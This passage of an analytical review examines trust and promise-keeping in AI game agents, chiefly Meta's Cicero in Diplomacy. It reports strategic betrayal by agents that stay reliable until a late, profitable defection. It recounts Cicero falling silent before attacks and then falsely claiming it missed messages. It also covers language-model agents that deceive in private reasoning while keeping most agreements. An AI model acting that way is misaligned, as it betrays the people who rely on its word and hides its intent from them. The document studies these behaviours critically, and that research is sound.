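|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability (one item from that scale) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution and support | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Own contribution and support | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Participants rated the rule-based agent slightly below the human partner on cooperativity, a statistically significant difference, and no differently on predictability. They rated the learned agent far below both. Since participants knew by then that both agents were artificial, a general prejudice against machines can't explain the gap between the two agents.

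People rated their own contribution about equally high with every partner (last row). With the learned agent, those who rated themselves higher tended to rate its competence lower. Attig and colleagues suggest that people's views of themselves may affect whom they blame when cooperation fails.

Rainbow may simply have been a bad partner for people, so this study is not clearly a second case of people rejecting a competent partner. Rainbow had trained with the rule-based agent, and Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most agents of this type play well only with partners they trained with. Attig and colleagues leave the comparison of their ratings with scores and errors to future work. They also did not ask about trust directly in their Hanabi questionnaires, although in their studies of a chatbot and a car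 trip planner, perceived cooperativity correlated strongly with perceived trustworthiness.

In other studies, score and trust have risen together. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) tested an agent that adapts to its partner's strategy, with 119 participants. Teams scored higher with it than with either of two comparison agents, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of the two. In *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), the learned agent with better scores also got generally favourable ratings compared with other learned agents. But in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), teams of a person and an AI won 13 of 21 games, yet average trust in the AI was only 3, the middle of the scale. Winners gave it 3.36 and the rest 2.44, but the sample was so small that the difference could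 be due to chance.

### Why a competent partner can seem untrustworthy

The comments and ratings from the 2021 experiment suggest several reasons, one of which is that people could not tell what the agent's hints meant. Even Other-Play agents may use private codes, such as a colour hint that signals something about the fifth card. A person would have to watch many games to work out such a code, and these participants had only three games.

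The agent also ignored hints that people gave it. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant complained. A partner who misses a hint is worse than one who plays badly, because the person has used a shared token to give the hint and has no other way to correct the partner. Siu and colleagues report that after several such failures, a participant no longer saw the point of working with the agent.

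An agent's errors can also weaken trust. Hanabi players see their partner's cards, so a person can tell when the agent discards a card it could have played. People make mistakes too, but usually ones that another player can understand, such as forgetting an old hint. When an agent plays subtly for ten turns and then discards an obviously useful card, its partner can't predict when it will make another such error. Siu and colleagues suggest filtering out obvious mistakes, or penalising "trust-breaking" moves more heavily in training.

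Experts may struggle most with AI partners whose moves fit no familiar pattern. Siu and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of expert decisions, in which experienced people know what to do because they recognise a situation as typical, which is of little use with such a partner. They find some support in the scores, which correlated significantly with experience only in games with SmartBot. But the two correlations, 0.25 and 0.19, were too close to be strong evidence, and the experts' harsher ratings support the idea better.

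### When distrust is a mistake

Siu and colleagues use a definition of trust from John Lee and Katrina See, who call it an attitude "that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals". They call trust well calibrated if it matches what the agent can do. The three people who scored 24 with the Other-Play agent did much better with it than with SmartBot, yet they strongly preferred SmartBot. By that standard they look mistaken, at least if their goal was points.

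But a person in the middle of a game has to decide whether to play the card their partner has just pointed to, not whether the partner is good on average. In Fukushima and colleagues' data, the cards people played succeeded about 5.9 times for each failure with the best of the three agents, and 1.9 times with the worst. Suppose that losing a life does three times as much harm as a successful play does good. Coleman's condition then requires odds better than three to one, so on average these risks are worth taking with the best agent but not with the worst. Someone who became more cautious with the worst agent would be responding correctly to its hints, whatever the team's final score.

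People might have less reason to be cautious about an AI partner that adapts to them during play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play Hanabi and other cooperative games, and improve them by running test games. Some of the programs model how a partner responds, and some form conventions with the partner as they play. Given a written description of human conventions for Hanabi, the programs also scored higher than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows those conventions. No humans played in these games, so the experiment did not test whether people would trust such programs.

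People are usually right to distrust a hint they can't read, but they make a mistake if they conclude from it that the partner is bad for the score. Relying too much on a bad partner may be at least as common a mistake. The people in Fukushima and colleagues' data took about as much risk with the worst agent as with the best, which looks like too much reliance, though 122 of the 228 participants met only one agent and so had nothing to compare it with. The 2021 experiment did not measure whether people acted on the hints, so we can't tell which mistake they made. Siu and colleagues suggest adding such a measure, known as positive listening, in future work.

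### What a shared score leaves untested

In Hanabi, an agent has nothing to gain by betraying its partner. High trust in a Hanabi agent can therefore be a sound judgement of its competence and predictability, but it is not evidence of how honest the agent would be if it could gain by lying.

This limit affected how participants in Attig and colleagues' study answered the teaming questionnaire. Two items concerned putting the shared goal ahead of one's own. Answers to the item about oneself were almost unrelated to the rest of the scale, and people were unusually unsure how to answer the one about their partner. Attig and colleagues attribute this to the players having only a shared goal, with no separate goals to put second.

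## Commitments: how Cicero tied its messages to its planned moves

In Diplomacy, unlike Hanabi, a player can often gain by letting a partner down. A commitment, such as a promise to support another player's move into Belgium, requires both sincerity and performance. Sincerity means planning to take the action when making the promise, and performance means later taking it.

Whether a player means a promise is separate from whether the player keeps it. Suppose England promises France support into Belgium and means it, but then learns of an attack on London and keeps the unit at home. England has broken a sincere promise. Now suppose England makes the same promise while planning to attack France, then finds the attack too risky and gives the support after all. France gets Belgium and never learns that the promise was insincere. Everyone sees the orders after each turn, so anyone who has read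 the messages can check whether a promise was kept. Checking whether it was sincere requires knowing what the speaker planned when making it, and human players rarely leave a record of that. Cicero bases its messages on an explicit plan, so its designers could design it to be sincere and test whether it was.

If the rules of Diplomacy made agreements binding, performance would be guaranteed and allies would have no need to trust each other.

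### How punishment changes the value of a broken promise

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) compared enforced and unenforced agreements in Diplomacy games played only by AI agents. The agents, built at DeepMind, had learned no-press Diplomacy from human games and then by reinforcement learning. They negotiated through fixed forms instead of ordinary language. A contract between two agents listed the actions each could take on the next turn. In one version, the only contract available was peace, which barred each side from attacking the other's units or supply centres. In the other, a contract fixed every move both sides would make.

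To pick a contract of exact moves, the agents simulated the next turn and looked for a high value of

(d₁ − d₁⁰) · (d₂ − d₂⁰)

where d₁ and d₂ are the two agents' chances of winning with the contract, and d₁⁰ and d₂⁰ are their chances without it. This rule, the Nash bargaining solution, favours balanced deals. If both agents have a 10 percent chance without a deal, a contract that raises them to 14 and 11 percent scores 4 × 1 = 4, while one that raises both to 12.5 percent scores 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not negotiate. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 1.6 times.

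Kramár and colleagues then removed the enforcement and added agents that could break contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts like any other agent but chooses its moves as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, then compares its best move that keeps the contract with its best move that breaks it and plays the more valuable one. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. Both types negotiate the same way honest agents do and choose their moves only after signing, so it is hard to say whether their promises are sincere, though it is easy to check whether they keep them.

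Two kinds of defender respond to a broken contract. A Binary Negotiator makes no more agreements with the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent also tries to make the offender lose. It switches from maximising its own chance of winning, V_i, to maximising V_i − V_j, where V_j is the offender's chance. Suppose one move gives the Sanctioning Agent a 20 percent chance and the offender 30 percent, while another gives them 18 and 20 percent. An ordinary agent would choose the first move. The Sanctioning Agent values the moves at −10 and −2, so it chooses the second, which lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the offender's by 10.

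Refusing further deals reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and in some games reversed it. Sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won much less often than they did.

An agent that breaks contracts at every small opportunity is easy to punish, so Kramár and colleagues also built the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is above a set threshold and the other players' power to retaliate is below another. They searched for the thresholds at which it won most often against six Sanctioning Agents. With the best settings, it kept 99.8 percent of its peace contracts and 99.7 percent of its contracts for exact moves. When it broke a peace contract, it did so on average on turn 82, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53 percent of the games in which it broke one. Overall, it won only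 1.7 percent more often than a Sanctioning Agent with peace contracts, and 1.0 percent more often with contracts for exact moves.

Punishment therefore removed nearly all of the gain from breaking agreements, and an agent that cared only about winning became almost entirely reliable, but only because betrayal rarely benefited it. A partner who judged it by its 99.8 percent record would have had no warning of the late turn when betrayal did benefit it.

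The result also depends on favourable conditions. It is clear whether someone has broken a contract that lists the permitted moves, but harder to tell with a message such as "I'll help you in the north". Sanctions also disadvantage the agents that impose them. If the Sanctioning Agents had gone on learning, they might have stopped punishing or begun to break contracts themselves. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) suggests that lasting cooperation may need further support, such as repeated games against the same opponents or a reputation system.

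### Labelling human messages with plans

Cicero negotiates with people in ordinary English. Its designers focused on sincerity by tying each message to the plan Cicero has when it writes the message. Bakhtin and colleagues call this plan an intent, and define it as the set of moves that Cicero and the player it is addressing would most probably make if neither wrote anything more.

The training data consisted of 125,261 game records from the website webDiplomacy.net. Of these games, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages. Meta trained an existing language model with 2.7 billion parameters to predict each message from the conversation so far, the position on the board and the recent orders. A model trained only this way would write like a typical player and would lie as players do, and its messages would not be tied to Cicero's plans. Meta therefore needed to label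 every message with the intent behind it, but the records contained only players' messages and final orders.

A player's final orders are poor labels for the plan behind a message. Suppose a player wrote "I'll support you" and then attacked. If the attack were the label, the model would learn to promise support whenever Cicero planned to attack. The final orders are also wrong as labels when a player was sincere but changed plans later in the turn.

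Meta dealt with the lies by training a separate model to predict moves from conversations, using only turns that seemed truthful. The researchers estimated how likely each turn was to provoke a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next one, then removed the 5 percent with the highest estimates. To deal with later changes of plan, they showed the model each conversation only up to the current message. They then added a line from each player confirming the orders, so that the model would predict moves as if the plans were final.

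The resulting model labelled the messages in the training data. A false promise of support was usually labelled "support", because an honest player would have meant that. The language model therefore learned how people word sincere promises, even from messages that were lies. On 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the predicted moves included the right ones 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the simplest version of the method.

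Experts then judged messages that the finished language model wrote in 126 game situations, before any filtering. They found 93 percent consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83 percent for a version that saw the board but no intent and 76 percent for one that saw only the conversation. The labels therefore improved consistency, though the experts had picked these situations because they were interesting, not at random. The method is probably weakest where honesty matters most. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely announce hostile plans truthfully, so the model had few examples of what an honest player writes to someone they are about to attack.

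### From a plan to a message

Cicero first predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations. These predictions have to account for promises without assuming that all of them will be kept. A model that only imitates people is easy to fool. In an example from Meta AI (2022), a player writes "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In human games, such messages appear almost only after a real agreement, so an imitating agent might move the unit even if there was no agreement. Cicero uses piKL, the method that balances expected value against human habits, rather than a separate lie detector. With piKL, it predicts moves that both fit the conversation and make sense for the player concerned.

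Cicero then chooses its own best move, which becomes its half of the intent. For the recipient's half, it picks the move that is best for Cicero from those that the recipient is reasonably likely to make and that a person might plausibly discuss at that point. This lets Cicero propose plans as well as announce them.

Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the process with an example in which Cicero plays England. England has suggested to France that both try to move into the English Channel, so that they block each other. France refuses, because its fleet in Brest has to go to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy. In response, Cicero makes a new plan in which England's fleet in London goes to the North Sea and France's fleet goes to the Mid-Atlantic. The language model receives these two moves along with the board and the conversation, and writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

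Filters check each message before Cicero sends it. A set of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense, such as a reference to the wrong province. In a test on 362 messages that experts had marked as sensible or not, the classifiers caught 83 percent of the nonsense. In the tournament games, they rejected about half of the messages they checked.

Another filter checks for messages that contradict the intent. It estimates from the conversation how likely England is to move to the North Sea, with and without the new message. "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then" raises the estimate, so the message passes. A message saying England would enter the Channel anyway would lower the estimate, and the filter should reject it.

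Another filter is meant to remove messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects. A player who truthfully announces "rock" in rock, paper, scissors loses, and a truthful message about a planned attack in Diplomacy likewise helps the victim defend. Cicero therefore takes eight candidate messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and calculates what its planned move would then be worth. If the values for the best and worst candidates differ enough, it discards the bottom three and chooses at random from the rest. Meta set the threshold so that this would happen about 15 percent of the time.

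This last filter makes Cicero less open without making it write anything false. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on Cicero, said that it learned not to volunteer information but would usually answer a specific question honestly. He gave no figures for this.

### How many contradictions get through

The last safeguard of Cicero's sincerity is a filter for messages that contradict its intent, but the filter misses some of them. Meta tested it on 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero had played with people. Experts had marked 20 of these messages as contradicting the intent. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65 percent) and also rejected 24 percent of the other messages. Meta used the same messages to set the filter's threshold, so it may perform somewhat worse on new ones.

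Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, and these numbers suggest that roughly one to five of them contradicted its plan. If 7 contradictions and about 755 other messages got through the filter, just under 1 percent of the messages sent were contradictions. In the 126 situations that experts chose as interesting, 7 percent of messages contradicted the plan before filtering, and the same filter would leave about 3 percent. The other filters may have caught some of these contradictions.

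Such errors don't always look like lies. In one test game, Cicero, as Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice, then told Italy that it disliked the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, pointed out that the idea had been Cicero's. A contradiction like this is more likely to damage an ally's confidence than to gain Cicero anything.

### What happens to a promise after Cicero sends it

Even a message that passes every filter commits Cicero to very little. Cicero plans again each time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest plan. Suppose Cicero, playing England, tells France that its London fleet will move to the North Sea. If Germany makes a better offer a minute later, the fleet may go elsewhere, even though the message to France was sincere when Cicero sent it. *We Need to Talk About Cicero* objects that the Cicero paper doesn't make clear how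 long Cicero's moves must stay consistent with its words. The technical supplement suggests that the period is very short, since Cicero can change its plan as soon as the next message is sent or received.

Cicero does give some weight to the conversation when it chooses a move. It picks the action a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is the share of the final score that Cicero expects from the action, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would take it after the same conversation. Suppose a person would be ten times as likely to keep a promise as to break it in a particular way. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 10, or about 0.007. Cicero will break the promise if it expects to gain more than 0.7 percentage points of the final score by doing so. An equal share of the score is 14.3 percent, so the bonus settles close decisions and little else. It isn't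 strictly a reward for honesty either, because τ imitates people, who sometimes break promises themselves.

Cicero often has a better reason to follow through, since joint moves need both players. If France has made a move that relies on England's support, giving that support may well be England's best move too. But this reason no longer applies when an ally has left a border open and Cicero would gain more by attacking.

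In the games that Kramár and colleagues ran, the threat of punishment filled that gap. Cicero's planning includes little that could serve the same purpose. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it treated conversation purely in terms of the current turn and did not model how its messages might affect relationships over a whole game. The part of the system that estimates future scores takes the board and recent moves as input, but none of the messages. It can learn that attacking a neighbour tends to bring retaliation, but it cannot take into account whether Cicero had promised that neighbour peace. A human victim would probably resent the attack more if it had.

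A change of plan also does not prompt Cicero to warn the other player. The component that decides when to write to someone takes the conversation and the board as input, but not the intent. Extra rules make Cicero open a conversation on some turns, for example when its first plan of the turn involves helping the other player, but no rule makes it correct an earlier promise. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that Cicero can state a plan, drop it seconds later and carry on the conversation without mentioning the change.

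Two further compromises weaken the link between messages and plans. In fast games, Cicero ran a separate process for each conversation, and a new message from one player did not interrupt the writing of a message to another, so a message could reflect a slightly outdated plan. Intents also included moves for the following turn, but Cicero did not plan these. It took them from a model of what people would be likely to discuss. A promise about the next turn was therefore a guess at what a human player might say, and Cicero had not calculated whether it would later choose to keep it.

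Answering questions on Reddit in December 2022 as MetaAI_Official, the design team wrote that Cicero does not always follow through on what it has discussed, because its plans may change, but that it does not intentionally lie. The design supports that claim for most messages about the current turn, apart from errors that the filters miss. It gives players much less assurance that Cicero will keep a promise, which is what they depend on when they receive one. Whether a system that works this way deceives people is disputed.

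### The 2022 league

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, where it played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It faced 82 different people, who saw no usernames and did not learn until later that one player was an AI agent. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Games lasted at most eight game years, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held.

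Cicero averaged 25.8 percent of the score in its games, about 1.8 times an equal share among seven players. The six people in each game split the rest, averaging 12.4 percent each. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. These results are strong evidence that Cicero could negotiate and plan well enough to beat most of the people it met, at least when they had little time to examine its messages.

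Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's dialogue as "largely honest and helpful", but they did not count how many promises it made, kept or broke. The closest measure they give is successful coordination, in which one player supports another's move and the other player makes that move. Cicero took part in 2.6 of these per game, compared with 3.5 for the people in the same games. The moves it had planned at the start of each turn, before any conversation, would have produced only 2.1, so talking evidently helped it to coordinate. The count does not show whether the failures came from broken promises, misunderstandings or a lack of agreements.

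The trial also doesn't show whether honesty helped Cicero win. Goff told Vice that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, but the paper reports no games in which people faced a version without intents. Its all-AI games don't support his claim. Against six agents that imitated human players, Cicero scored 32.0 percent, and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5 percent. Against six copies of Cicero, the same version scored 14.5 percent, almost exactly an equal share. These tests are weak evidence in either direction, because the imitating agents responded mainly to the number of friendly messages they received, whatever the messages promised, and a version without filters sends more. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran an experiment to find out whether Cicero kept its word to people, comparing what players wrote with what they did.

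## Broken promises counted in games between people and Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues arranged 24 games of full Diplomacy between people and Cicero. They recruited two to four people per game from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for about three hours of play, and gave the remaining seats to copies of Cicero. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero 99. Games typically finished after 14 movement turns, each with ten minutes for negotiation. Unlike the people in the 2022 league, these players knew from the start that a computer was taking part, but not which powers it controlled.

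Before each round of negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning. They marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which of the other powers were AI agents. For Cicero, the researchers took the planned moves directly from its software. The games produced 27,665 messages. Cicero sent 20,270, about 205 per seat, and people sent 7,395, about 107 per seat.

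Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59 percent of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally strong. The additional wins are good evidence that Cicero was the stronger player. People did worst as Austria, finishing with an average of 1.0 supply centres compared with Cicero's 7.9, and nearly matched Cicero as Italy, with 3.9 compared with 4.1.

### What counts as a broken commitment

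Suppose England has a fleet in Norway and offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, from where Germany could later take St Petersburg. Germany agrees, then attacks Norway instead. Wongkamjan and colleagues call this a broken commitment. Let a be a move that player i has told another player it will make, and let F_i be the set of orders that i finally submits. Then

BC(a, F_i) = 1 if a ∉ F_i, and 0 otherwise

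so a player breaks a commitment when the promised move is missing from the orders. Agreeing to a move that someone else proposes counts as promising it.

A promise counts as broken if the player doesn't make the promised move, even if the player meant to keep it. For example, Germany might sincerely promise England that it will move to Sweden, then move to Denmark to defend against France without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat this as a form of deception even without deceptive intent, because it leaves England with a false belief. Under the formula, the promise would be broken even if Germany had warned England in time.

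They define persuasion in a similar way. Let a now be a move that player i suggests to player j, and let P_j be the moves that j was planning before the negotiation. Then

Per(P_j, a, F_j) = 1 if a ∈ F_j and a ∉ P_j, and 0 otherwise

If Germany was planning to move to the North Sea but goes to Sweden after England suggests it, England has persuaded Germany.

To apply these definitions to thousands of messages, the researchers trained a parser, a program that translates each message into a formal description of who will do what. They trained and tested it on 8,878 hand-annotated passages from earlier games. About half of the passages mentioned no move. The parser scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the human annotations, so it often got some part of a message wrong.

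### Who broke more promises

The table shows the results for each pairing, including messages between copies of Cicero:

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
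| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but they compare rates per message, and many messages contain no promise. Cicero wrote almost twice as many messages per seat as people did, which lowers its rate if much of the extra text was small talk. The difference nearly disappears when broken promises are counted per seat. Cicero broke 130 commitments over 99 seats, or 1.3 per game, and people broke 98 over 69 seats, or 1.4 per game. An ally would most want to know what share of their promises Cicero and people broke, but the paper does not report how many promises there were.

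The detector also makes errors. Experts checked 4,792 messages by hand and confirmed 20 of the 39 that the detector had flagged as broken commitments, a precision of 0.51. The detector missed 8 of the 28 that the experts found, a recall of 0.71. About half of the broken commitments in the table are therefore probably false alarms. In one example, Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if an attack dislodged its unit, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move to Serbia.

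The experts checked messages from people and Cicero together, so their results don't show how much false alarms distort the comparison between the two. If 70 percent of the flags on Cicero's messages to people were correct, but only 40 percent of the flags on people's messages were, both would have broken commitments in about 0.53 percent of their messages. If every honest message were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, the true gap would be wider than the one in the table. With a detector this imprecise, a difference of half a percentage point is weak evidence in either direction.

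The detector also misses some kinds of broken promise. It looks for specific moves, so it cannot register a false promise of alliance. In one game, Cicero, playing Turkey, proposed an alliance to the person playing Italy, who lied by replying "Of course!" The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses agreements that players reach over a long exchange. In one such case, France and Germany agreed to keep units out of their border provinces, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. These gaps probably hide more broken promises by people than by Cicero, whose messages the researchers describe as more transactional and less concerned with building alliances.

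Cicero could let people down without breaking any stated promise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who worked on Cicero. He recalls that once Cicero had decided to attack a player, or do something else the player would dislike, it stopped writing to them. By his account, Cicero generated honest messages about its plan, but its filter for strategic value rejected them all.

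If Cicero was still working with that player on the next turn, it would quite often apologise and say it hadn't seen the message in time. Zijlstra presumes that it picked up this excuse from human games, where players often write it after a silence. He says the excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero didn't keep using it on the same person. He gives no figures for how often this happened. Neither the silence nor the excuse contains a promised move, so the detector would not flag either, whether or not they are deceptive.

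The count therefore provides no evidence that Cicero broke promises to people more often than they broke promises to it. The count is also too weak to show that Cicero was the more reliable ally.

### Lies that people told

People's own labels are better evidence of sincerity than their orders are. People marked 318 of their messages as lies, 273 of them to Cicero and 45 to other people. The paper reports these as 3.7 percent and 0.6 percent of all the messages that people sent. Because people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, the sixfold gap between these percentages overstates how much more likely a message to Cicero was to be marked as a lie.

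People lied in 273 of their 5,151 messages to Cicero (5.3 percent) and 45 of their 2,276 messages to each other (2.0 percent), so they lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often. (The message totals add up to 32 more than the 7,395 the paper reports, too few to matter.) This gap is much narrower than the published figures imply, but it is still unlikely to be due to chance if messages are treated as independent.

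Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it would not hold a grudge. Another possibility is that Cicero was usually the strongest player on the board, and people lie to whoever they are fighting. In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, a news article about the study, Lee reports that people lied more to Cicero once they recognised it as an AI. The study's figures do not separate lies told before that point from lies told after it.

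The lie labels and the broken commitments do not match well. People lied to Cicero more often than to each other, yet they broke slightly fewer commitments to it per message. Experts judged 1,611 of people's messages and considered 16 of them lies. The senders had marked only 3 of those 16 as lies, along with 72 others that the experts did not consider lies.

One reason is that people sometimes make a promise sincerely and then change their minds. In one game, Germany asked France to keep Burgundy clear. France agreed and marked its answer as true, then moved into Burgundy. Another reason is that people often lie about relationships, which orders can't confirm or refute. Cicero has no comparable lie rate because it did not mark its messages as true or false. The researchers had its planned moves but used them to measure persuasion rather than sincerity.

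### Lies that people suspected

People marked 14.4 percent of the messages they received from Cicero as lies (1,005 of 6,960), compared with 7.1 percent of the messages from other people (162 of 2,276). So people suspected Cicero about twice as often as each other, although the detector flagged Cicero's messages to people about half as often. In a survey with 42 responses, 45 percent agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17 percent that the AI players had.

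Most of these suspicions seem to have been wrong. Experts reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received. Recipients had marked 289 of these as lies, and the experts agreed that 5 of those were lies. The experts also found 7 lies that the recipients had believed.

People did little better with each other, correctly identifying five of 45 lies, or 11 percent. The paper reports this as 0.2 percent of 2,276 messages, but nearly all of those messages contained no lie. Recipients marked 7.1 percent of messages from people as lies, so marking the same number at random would have caught about three.

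One reason for the extra suspicion may be that Cicero's messages were inconsistent over time. Lee quotes Jonathan May, one of the study's co-authors, who calls what Cicero says over a whole game "garbage" that does not reflect what it is actually doing. Bakhtin and colleagues found that 93 percent of test messages were consistent with Cicero's plan, which seems to conflict with May's account. Both can be true because Cicero kept changing its plan. Each message could match the plan at that moment and still contradict earlier messages, which would look much like lying to the person reading them.

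### Whether people followed Cicero's suggestions

Acting on another player's suggestion usually means relying on that player, so the persuasion results are the study's closest behavioural measure of trust. People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8 percent of their messages. People adopted 21.1 percent of the moves that other people suggested, but only 10.9 percent of those Cicero suggested. The detector was more accurate for persuasion than for broken commitments, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72.

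This is fairly good evidence that people were less willing to act on Cicero's suggestions. In the survey, 52 percent disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AI players, compared with 31 percent for players in general. People may have distrusted Cicero because it was an AI, or its suggestions may have been worse for them. Games in which people believed Cicero was human would help separate these explanations, but every player in this study knew a computer was present.

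Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that people could reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero. They measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of AI agents that a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect result. The average score was 0.58 after the first movement turn and 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had never played against Cicero reached 0.77, and returning players did better.

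These scores are less impressive than they look, because on average about two thirds of a person's six opponents were copies of Cicero. If the F-score treats Cicero as the category to find, someone who labelled every opponent as an AI agent would have scored about 0.8. Players probably recognised Cicero to some extent, since they suspected it and lied to it more often. But only 29 percent of survey responses agreed that the player could identify all the AIs.

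### Cicero with nothing useful to say

To find out whether Cicero's results depended on its messages, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. In 60 games the three wrote ordinary English, and in another 60 they could send only information about moves. In the last 60, the software replaced their messages with random ones from old human games, matched only for sender, recipient and year.

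The type of message made no statistically significant difference. The best condition, with information about moves only, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95 percent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. The researchers take this as evidence that Cicero wins through tactics rather than communication.

That is plausible, but the interval includes a gain of almost one supply centre, in a game where the average player holds just under five. Copies of Cicero were also the hardest players to persuade, which makes them a poor test of what messages can achieve. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to repeat the comparison against people in future work, with Cicero limited to information about moves. It is therefore still unknown whether Cicero would have beaten people as often without its conversation.

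### Promises by newer language models

Cicero needed special training for Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software with which general-purpose language models can play the full game without it. All the players in their experiments were AI agents. To measure reliability, they tracked the promises of one model playing France, over eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out and classified the promises, and another judged from the next set of orders whether France had kept them. These are the shares of promises that the models broke:

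| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral Small | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not to attack | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| To join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| To support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Average betrayal rates ranged from 35.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 percent for Kimi K2. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76 percent, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

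Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have limited their freedom most. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A player can keep a promise not to interfere by doing nothing, but supporting an ally requires a valid order that matches the ally's move exactly. In the researchers' main benchmark, between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid, and the AI judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the "betrayals" may be mistakes.

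The judge is another source of doubt. Three runs of GPT-4o on 50 messages agreed 84 percent of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The judge was therefore fairly consistent, but it could still have been wrong. Most of the opponents were also small models, which may have given France unusual opportunities to break promises.

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, compared how people and language models negotiate. They took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games and had three fairly small models write a reply in place of one player. An AI judge looked for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. The models differed clearly from people, and all three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts. Further training on human messages made their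 style more human. The researchers chose those messages from rounds after which the player gained supply centres, without checking whether the messages were honest. The models never played a game, so the study does not show whether they would have kept their word.

No published study appears to have tested a language model from 2026 in full Diplomacy with people. The nearest equivalent, *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler game based on Risk, in which four players with secret goals compete for territory and can make private, non-binding deals. Forty people played a total of 82 games, each with one person and three language-model agents. The human players kept 65.4 percent of their agreements.

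The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with only AI players. A mix of six models kept 70.2 percent of its agreements, and the difference from people could easily be chance (p = 0.43). Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7 percent, significantly more than people did. The paper's abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than language-model agents, but the difference was significant only for Gemini. The figures also compare people dealing with AI agents to AI agents dealing with each other, so they do not show how well the agents kept agreements with people.

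Each agent wrote private reasons for its messages, and O'Neill and colleagues used another model to judge from those reasons whether the agent was being deceptive. In the all-AI games, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mix of models did, but it deceived in 31.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 20.2 percent for the mix. In a larger set of all-AI games, the researchers instructed agents to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1 to 83.0 percent and the agents' win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 percent. The share of agreements they kept fell only from 70.6 to 62.2 percent, so an ally who judged them by that alone would have noticed little of the change.

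## Deception: the dispute over whether Cicero lied

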